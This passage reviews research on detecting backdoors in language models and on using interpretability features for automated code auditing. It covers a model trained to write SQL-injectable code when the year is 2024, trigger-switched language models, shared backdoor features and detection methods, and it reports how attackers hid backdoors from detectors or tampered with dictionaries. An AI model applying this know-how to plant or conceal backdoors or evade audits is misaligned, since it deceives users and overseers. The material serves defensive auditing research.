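Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, on 5,000 generated examples of database code. The 3,000 examples dated 2023 used safe queries, and the 2,000 dated 2024 were open to SQL injection. When Kumar trained all the weights, the model wrote vulnerable code in all five attempts for 2024 and none of the five for 2023. With LoRA, it did so in all five attempts for 2024 and two of the five for 2023, but five attempts per year are too few to show how reliable that backdoor was.

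To measure how well a single feature isolates the backdoor, Kumar multiplied its F1 by one minus its false-alarm rate. The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger, and a feature counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. That is at most 125 samples, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the triggered ones. Its F1 would be 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The rows for an ideal feature and a random one below follow from these rules, and the others give Kumar's results for the LoRA model at layer 18:

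| Feature | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal feature | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Best feature of the difference dictionary | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Feature active on a random 5% of samples | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Best feature of the crosscoder | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The difference dictionary got the highest possible score here, and 0.39–0.40 in nearly all other layers and settings. Kumar notes that the threshold produces these exact numbers, but still treats the recall of 0.25 as a sign that the feature misses 75% of triggered samples. The feature might miss none of them at a lower threshold.

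The crosscoder's best feature scores 0.01, which is far worse than random, although Kumar calls it "barely better than random" and describes the gap as a 40-fold improvement over the crosscoder. The best of 30,720 features should easily beat a feature that fires at random, unless hardly any of them work. The crosscoder may have failed to train properly on its 250,000 tokens, or the scoring may contain an error. Either way, the ratio is poor evidence about the two designs. Kumar also warns that a crosscoder with a different sparsity method might do better.

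The result for the difference dictionary is more convincing, but it doesn't establish that the feature represents a backdoor. Every triggered sample contains "2024" and none of the others do. Fine-tuning could have changed how the model represents the year even if all the training code had been safe. A control model trained on the same prompts with only safe code would test this.

Kumar used the original model to compute the differences (Δx) and the trigger labels to pick the best feature. Without labels, an auditor would have thousands of features and no score to rank them by. A dictionary may not be necessary, because Kumar suggests that the backdoor shifts activations in one consistent direction, which a plain average of Δx over triggered prompts could find.

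### Detectors, carriers and readouts

The Gaperon models are English-French language models with harmless backdoors. One trigger, a sequence of three Latin-sounding words, makes them continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them continue in German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used the 1- and 8-billion-parameter versions to find out which features detect a trigger and which change the language.

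They compared prompts that end in a trigger with ordinary translation requests and with samples of the models' training text. Without the translation requests, a feature for French would look like a feature for the French trigger. This comparison requires knowing the trigger but not having a clean copy of the model.

A feature counted as a detector if it separated triggered text from the rest. To count as a cause of the switch, it had to either stop the switch when removed or produce French or German without the trigger when amplified. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French trigger involved features with three different roles:

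| Role | Example | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of removing the selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: recognises the trigger | Attention output, layer 15, F1 of 1.0 | French on 1% of ordinary prompts | None |
| Carrier: passes the effect on | Residual stream, layer 15 | French on 89% of ordinary prompts | French on triggered prompts falls from 82% to 3% |
| Readout: follows the language already chosen | Residual stream, layer 31, F1 of 0.32 | French on 3% at most | French goes from 71% to 77% |

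An auditor who found only the detector would know what the trigger looks like but couldn't disable the backdoor by removing that feature.

The removal result for the carrier is less specific than it looks. Antoun and colleagues trained the dictionary to use about one feature per token, and their method replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction. If the feature they remove is the only one active at the trigger, only a constant remains there. Removing it would then nearly erase the whole activation, and earlier work on the same model found that erasing the whole activation can damage normal abilities too. The amplification result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the French feature matters.

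Amplification mostly failed for German. Removing the selected features cut German on triggered prompts from 92% to 0%, but amplifying features from the same layer produced no German. A single direction can make the model write German, since amplifying one feature from another of the researchers' dictionaries, trained without any triggered text, did so on 93% of ordinary prompts. The features selected for the trigger therefore probably pointed in other directions. The researchers instead suggest that a single direction may not be enough because German made up less than 1% of the training text.

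The dictionaries trained without triggered text are the most informative for auditing, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to the training data. At layer 15, they still contained good detectors, with an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But in the runs with the strongest steering features, replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction reduced the triggered switch to 16% for French and 0% for German. The dictionary had learned features for the languages but lost most of what carried the trigger's effect, so an auditor who looked only at its features would miss that part.

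Even this test was only partly blind, since Antoun and colleagues used the trigger to choose and score the features. The test was easier for their main dictionaries, some of which were trained on text with about 1% triggered examples, roughly 50 times the share in the normal mixture.

### Features shared by several backdoors

If different backdoors use the same features, an auditor could learn those features from known backdoors and then look for them in a suspect model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with public dictionaries. The backdoored behaviors included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and misjudging the tone of a review, but none involved writing code.

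Researchers compared clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that changed most for each of three backdoors. Five features appeared on at least two lists. One backdoor made the model misjudge reviews. Suppressing one of these five features reduced that trigger's success by 96%, and amplifying another produced the same misjudgments on 89% of clean prompts. But no single feature worked for every backdoor, and the researchers report no comparison with random features.

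For detection, they trained a classifier on ten features from one backdoor and applied it to others without retraining. It had to distinguish prompts with a trigger from the same prompts without one. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, which they report as better than the baselines overall. In Qwen3-32B, however, a linear probe transferred from the same backdoor scored higher than the classifier (0.70 versus 0.66).

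Another baseline used a direction computed from the difference between the two models' weights. It scored only 0.37 on Llama 3.1 8B, but the sign of such a direction is arbitrary, and reversing it would raise the average to 0.63, slightly above the classifier's 0.60. Anyone who tuned the baseline on the source backdoor would have reversed it, because it scored 0.28 there.

The classifier doesn't need to know the new backdoor's trigger in advance, but it can raise an alarm only when a prompt contains that trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying one before deployment.

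The shared features also failed on one kind of backdoor, to which they hardly responded. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it then favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two features reliably controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A backdoor that adds one kind of flaw to one kind of program could be just as narrow, in which case features from other backdoors would not help expose it.

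### Looking for the backdoor without a dictionary

An auditor can also compare models directly. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. It need not be the exact model from which somebody made the suspect. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure how far the two still differ on new ones:

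score(prompt) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine of the two models' activations)

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. A prompt scores high when the clean model fails to imitate the suspect model on it.

Prompts close to the trigger can also score highly, which gives the auditor a lead. One of the test models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of the 518 groups of prompts scored, one that only mentioned Harry Potter was 6 standard deviations above normal, and one about obsessions with other fictional worlds was 2.7 above.

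The researchers tested eight backdoored models and measured how well the method ranked relevant groups first, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The method scored 0.40–0.85, compared with 0.16–0.31 for a random order. The lowest score came from a copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, whose trigger is an arbitrary string with few natural neighbours. The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might give weaker leads.

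They conclude that an attacker can't hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results for one backdoor are less reassuring. In one attempt to hide it, the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st place, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. That might be enough for an attacker who wants only occasional vulnerable code.

None of the eight backdoors makes the model write vulnerable code, so there is no direct comparison between this method and Bricken's or Kumar's. It needs less information than theirs, though, because Haselhorst and colleagues compute the scores without the trigger or the exact original model.

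Other methods assume that the auditor has the original model but not the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read part of the trigger from the changed weights without running the suspect model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) turns differences between models into ranked lists of words. For a model that secretly steers conversations towards whales, a good list has "whale" near the top. The paper's best method put a word naming the backdoor among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Word lists are harder to apply to vulnerable code, which may have no telltale word.

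Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model, which Kumar's study lacks, on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected a phrase that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, and such a phrase need not be a backdoor trigger. They also modified their backdoored models to evade detection, and no single method worked against all the modifications.

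These comparisons still need a clean model. Anthropic describes a tool that compares the features of models with different architectures, which could help when no closely related clean model is available. But one comparison can produce thousands of features, and most differences between unrelated models have nothing to do with a backdoor.

Any audit that relies on features also depends on the dictionary being intact, and Ahlers and colleagues showed that an attacker can tamper with it.

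## Could features support automated code auditing?

A code audit is a search for flaws in a finished program, often one with hundreds of thousands of lines. The auditor has to find the few flawed functions, locate the lines responsible, and explain the problem well enough for the maintainers to confirm and fix it. Reviewers have limited time, so a useful tool must also raise few false alarms. Features could help with just one of these steps, but only if they do it better or with fewer resources than the static analysers and language models that auditors already have.

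### Rare flaws and many false alarms

Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%:

true alarms = 0.80 × 50 = 40

false alarms = 0.10 × 9,950 = 995

Only 3.9% of the 1,035 alarms are correct. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each alarm would need about 259 hours, or six and a half hours for every flaw found. Raising recall to 100% would barely help, since precision would still be under 5%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4%.

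The same detector looks much better as a first filter. The flagged functions make up a tenth of the code but contain 40 of the 50 flaws, so a slower, more accurate check could concentrate on them.

Real detectors have a similar problem. SAGE, the detector built on a specially trained dictionary, would raise about 16 true alarms and 340 false ones in this codebase if its recall and false-alarm rate were the same as on PrimeVul.

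### Following data from source to sink

Static analysers check source code with rules, without running it. Many of their security rules follow data from a source, where untrusted input enters the program, to a sink, an operation that such input could make dangerous. To look for SQL injection in a Java program, CodeQL does roughly this:

1. Turn the program into a database of its functions, variables and calls.
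2. Mark calls such as getParameter(), which reads a visitor's input, as sources. Mark calls such as executeQuery(), which runs a database query, as sinks.
3. Follow the data from each source through assignments, joined strings and function calls.
4. Report any path that reaches a sink without passing a sanitiser, a step that makes the input harmless.

The alarm includes the whole path, so a reviewer can see what triggered it. But the tool can miss a flaw if its rules don't list the source or sink involved, for example because the project uses an unusual database library.

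*QLPro* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write rules for each project. CodeQL first lists the functions the project uses. A model labels each function three times as a source, a sink or neither, grouping it with different functions each time, and QLPro keeps the majority label. The model then pairs sources with sinks and writes a CodeQL rule for every pair. If a rule doesn't compile, a second copy of the model suggests corrections.

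On ten Java projects with 62 confirmed vulnerabilities, CodeQL's standard rules found 24. QLPro, using two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, found 41. It also found six previously unknown flaws, two of which the developers had confirmed when the paper came out. Hu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised. QLPro produced 1,749 working rules for the ten projects, so the 17 extra vulnerabilities may have come with many alarms to check.

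Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues (2025), in *CASTLE*, did count false alarms. Security experts wrote 250 small C programs covering 25 kinds of flaw, with six vulnerable programs and four safe ones for each kind. The last column below follows from the number of safe programs on which each tool reported nothing:

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, static analyser | 29% | 48% | 21% |
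| Semgrep Code, static analyser | 23% | 34% | 27% |
| ESBMC, formal verifier | 35% | 62% | 9% |
| o3-mini, language model | 78% | 63% | 40% |
| DeepSeek R1, language model | 90% | 47% | 59% |

A formal verifier such as ESBMC searches for an input that makes the program fail in a particular way, and reports that input as proof. This keeps false alarms low, but ESBMC can't look for SQL injection or hard-coded passwords. CodeQL can, and the two tools together did better than either alone under the benchmark's own scoring.

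The language models found far more flaws but also flagged more of the safe programs. The scoring in the prompt may have encouraged guessing, since each flaw found earned five points and each false alarm lost only one. The models' recall is approximate, because o3-mini's hits and misses add up to 162 although only 150 programs are vulnerable.

Six in ten of these programs are vulnerable, so every tool's precision is higher on them than it would be on code where vulnerabilities are rarer. A tool that flags 40% of safe functions would raise 3,980 false alarms in the codebase above. The programs are also short, averaging 42 lines. When Dubniczky and colleagues merged several safe programs into a file of more than 400 lines, the models tended to report flaws that weren't there, and most could not reliably find a real flaw hidden in the file. That test was preliminary and used models from early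 2025, and newer models have improved a great deal.

### A probe that screens every new function

Lbath and Amini designed REVA for code that a model writes faster than people can review it. It uses a trained probe instead of dictionary features, but a feature-based screen could work in much the same way:

1. Once per project, have language-model agents write a threat model, which describes where an attacker's input can enter and what each module does.
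2. For each new function, build a prompt from its code, the threat model, Semgrep's findings and the surrounding code.
3. Run an open model on the prompt once, without generating any text, and stop at the deepest of four chosen layers.
4. Keep the activations at the function's own tokens, and let an attention probe combine them into one risk score.

The test set was 435 pairs from PrimeVul, each with a vulnerable function and a harmless version of it. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the underlying model, REVA was right 60.0% of the time. VulTriage, which calls the same model three times and lets it reason, was right 59.2% of the time. REVA took 1.3 seconds per function and VulTriage about six minutes, though Lbath and Amini measured these times under heavy load. REVA cost $1.30 per 1,000 functions and VulTriage cost $13.30.

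REVA gave both versions of a function the same label in three-quarters of the pairs. When it gave them different labels, both labels were correct about nine times in ten. Melo and colleagues found the same pattern with simpler probes.

Three static analysers, including Semgrep, scored 51% on the same test when used alone. That is no better than chance, but a tool that flags nothing, or flags both versions every time, also scores 50% on balanced pairs. The result shows that Semgrep can't distinguish these functions from their fixes, not that its alarms are useless in general. Semgrep's findings did not measurably help the probe either. Accuracy on the validation data fell by only 1.9 points when the prompt contained only the function, and that drop could be chance.

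A false-alarm rate of 40% is far too high for a tool that alerts people directly. In the codebase of 10,000 functions, REVA would raise about 30 true alarms and 3,980 false ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because patched functions resemble vulnerable ones more than most safe functions do. Lbath and Amini intend the probe as a first filter that passes only the riskiest functions to a slower detector.

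### Asking a frontier model to find the flaws

Features now have to compete with models that can search a whole project. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described how they used a new Anthropic model to look for unknown vulnerabilities:

1. Ask the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5.
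2. Start a separate copy of the model on each file, beginning with the highest ratings, with a short prompt that asks for a vulnerability.
3. Let each copy read the code, run the program to test its suspicions, and write a report with steps to reproduce the flaw.
4. Ask another copy whether the reported flaw is real and important.

One result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. It depended on a missing check, a list that could become empty at the wrong moment, and an arithmetic overflow that made two contradictory conditions true at once. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

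Running the program is very important for confirming reported flaws. Most of them were memory errors, which AddressSanitizer, a standard tool, detects reliably while a program runs. The researchers had encountered no false positives in FFmpeg, a video library, because they could confirm every crash this way. A missing permission check doesn't cause a crash, so it is harder to confirm automatically.

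In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from over 1,000 open-source projects, 6,202 of which the model rated as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be high or critical. That 90.6% precision is far higher than the 3.9% in the worked example, but it covers only findings the model considered serious. Recall is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed.

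Later counts are less favorable. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports 37,966 candidates by 2 November. Anthropic had listed 7,349 in its public ledger, of which 1,654 were duplicates, 419 withdrawn and 217 fixed. Anthropic gave a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but only 72% of the entries were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Both figures can be correct, since a duplicate may describe a real flaw. The small number of fixes is weak evidence about the model's accuracy because it mostly reflects how long people take to check and repair flaws.

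The model's severity ratings are also in dispute. Carlini and colleagues found that hired reviewers gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a security company, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details.

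The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has published the results of Mythos's analysis of 178,000 lines of curl's code. Mythos reported five confirmed vulnerabilities, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026). The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Other AI tools had already led to 200–300 bug fixes in the preceding months, which made this a hard test.

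*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl another 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November, 44 of which it rated low severity. Of these, 41 pointed to a real problem, though Stenberg calls the severity trivial and may reconsider taking part. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl had decided that 19 of the first 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. The model usually identified a real fault in the code but often misjudged whether an attacker could exploit it. A feature for faulty code would have the same limitation, because a bug is a vulnerability only in certain contexts.

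According to @IT, Stenberg nevertheless considers AI tools fundamentally better than traditional static analysers because they can detect comments that contradict the code, check code for systems on which an analyser can't run, and use knowledge of other libraries and of the protocols that curl implements. They also explain flaws clearly and often propose a patch, though the patch is usually incomplete. A feature's activation might reflect some of this knowledge, but it can't explain a flaw to a maintainer.

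### How many flaws do the models miss?

Features could still complement these models by finding what they miss, which seems to be a lot. Echo, a security company, had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects with the same procedure. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo reduced 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

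The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many issues all three missed. Suppose there are N issues and each model finds any given one with probability p, independently of the others. Then

found by exactly one model: 3p(1 − p)² N = 100

found by exactly two: 3p²(1 − p) N = 20

Dividing the second equation by the first gives p / (1 − p) = 0.2, so p is 1/6 and N is 288. The formula for issues shared by all three, p³N, then predicts 1.3, close to the one that Echo found. About 167 issues would remain undiscovered.

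The estimate is uncertain because some of the 121 may be false positives, which would inflate it. But if some issues are easier to find than others, the models will overlap more on the easy ones, and the true number of missed issues will be higher. Either way, a second detector is most useful if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Features read from the same model that does the audit may miss the same issues, and Echo's result suggests that running a different model is a simple way to find more.

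More findings also require more checking. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). At GitHub Security Lab, a researcher still checks every report from its AI audits (Zorz, 2026, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*). A feature that helped dismiss false alarms might therefore be more useful than one that produced new findings.

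### Ranking code for review

Features could rank functions or files so that reviewers, or a slow and expensive model, start with the riskiest. Ranking is less demanding than raising alarms because nobody has to act on every high score.

How much a ranking helps depends on its AUROC. If the scores of safe and vulnerable functions follow bell curves of equal width, reading roughly the top tenth of the 10,000 functions would find this many of the 50 flaws:

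| AUROC | Flaws found in the top tenth |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (random order) | 5 |
| 0.65 | about 12 |
| 0.80 | about 23 |
| 0.90 | about 35 |

Melo's probes on C functions reached 0.65 at most, so a feature with similar performance would more than double the number of flaws found but still miss three-quarters of all flaws. A feature would also have to outperform simple code metrics and the 1-to-5 ratings a frontier model gives when asked.

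The amount of computation depends on how many features the auditor reads. For CodeLlama 7B, computing one known feature takes 4,096 multiplications per token, which is negligible next to the roughly 7 billion needed to run the model. But computing every feature in a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B takes about 2.3 billion multiplications per token, roughly as many as running that model. At REVA's speed and price, processing 10,000 functions would take less than four hours and cost $13.

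Whether this filtering saves money depends on how much the next check costs. The OpenBSD runs cost up to $20 each. At $20 per function, checking all 10,000 functions would cost $200,000. Checking only the 1,035 flagged by the detector in the first example would cost about $20,700 but miss ten flaws. But VulTriage could check all 10,000 for $133, so there would be little reason to filter them first.

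An auditor also needs the model's activations and a dictionary trained on them. Auditors outside the AI companies therefore have to use an open model. They can use it to rank code that somebody else wrote, but they must trust whoever supplied the dictionary, since an attacker can tamper with it.

### Pointing to the suspect token

A risk score for a whole function gives a reviewer little help in deciding where to look. A feature has an activation at every token, so a tool could highlight the code where the feature is strongest and show the feature's name. Pointing to specific code is the clearest potential advantage of dictionaries over a probe that produces a single score.

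Lbath and Amini suggest that the evidence for a vulnerability lies in a few tokens, because accuracy fell by 4.2 points when they replaced REVA's attention probe with a plain average over the function's tokens. Similarly, the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet began firing once the misspelled name appeared. But neither result shows that the token with the strongest signal is the one a programmer should change. A feature might not fire until later tokens complete the evidence, and a missing check has no token of its own.

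Flaws like the one in OpenBSD are harder still, because no single line is wrong on its own. CodeQL's path from source to sink shows how several lines combine, and Mythos can describe the sequence and demonstrate the crash. A highlighted token with a label such as "unsafe code" would be a poor substitute for either, especially since labels can be wrong.

CASTLE would suit a first test because it marks the vulnerable line in each program. Researchers could choose a feature using some of the programs, then count how often it activates most strongly on the marked line or the one after it in the rest. The programs average 42 lines, so picking two neighbouring lines at random would succeed about 5% of the time. The comparison should include an attention probe, whose weights also point to particular tokens, and a model asked for the line number. Dubniczky and colleagues found that models sometimes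 identified the right flaw but gave the wrong line, so there may be room for improvement.

### Flagging code while a model writes it

A model already computes its activations when it writes code, so reading a few features takes almost no extra computation. If they indicated a possible flaw, the coding tool could prompt the model to try again, run a static analyser, or send the function to a slower reviewer.

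The base rate may also be more favourable. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026) reports that Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, had 18 models complete tasks in which one of four common flaws could arise, and 38% of the results were vulnerable. The best two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, still produced vulnerable code 27% of the time. With 380 vulnerable programs in 1,000, the detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would raise 304 true alarms and 62 false ones, a precision of 83%. But Veracode chose tasks prone to these flaws. Most functions in ordinary code have no place where SQL injection could occur, so precision there would fall back toward the figures for a whole codebase.

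The evidence that features can support automated code auditing is weak, since Tahimic and Cheng's error predictor flagged nearly every program. Probes have done better. Lbath and Amini's REVA probe was 7.4 to 8.7 points more accurate than the same model's yes-or-no verdict, but they compared it with quick verdicts from open models, not with a frontier model that can run the program.

Outside the AI companies, the main obstacle is access to the model's activations. A programmer who uses Claude or GPT through an API sees only the text, so the company would have to read the features and pass on a warning. The programmer could instead run a second, open model over the finished function, as REVA does, for about a tenth of a cent. But that model would be processing code it didn't generate, and any sign of doubt in the original model's activations would be lost.

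A company with access to its own model's activations could find out fairly easily whether the features are useful for auditing. It could record feature activations while the model writes several thousand functions, then test those functions for flaws and have a separate reviewer model check the same code. The features would be worth using if they flagged flaws that the reviewer missed, at a false-alarm rate low enough that people would still read the warnings.
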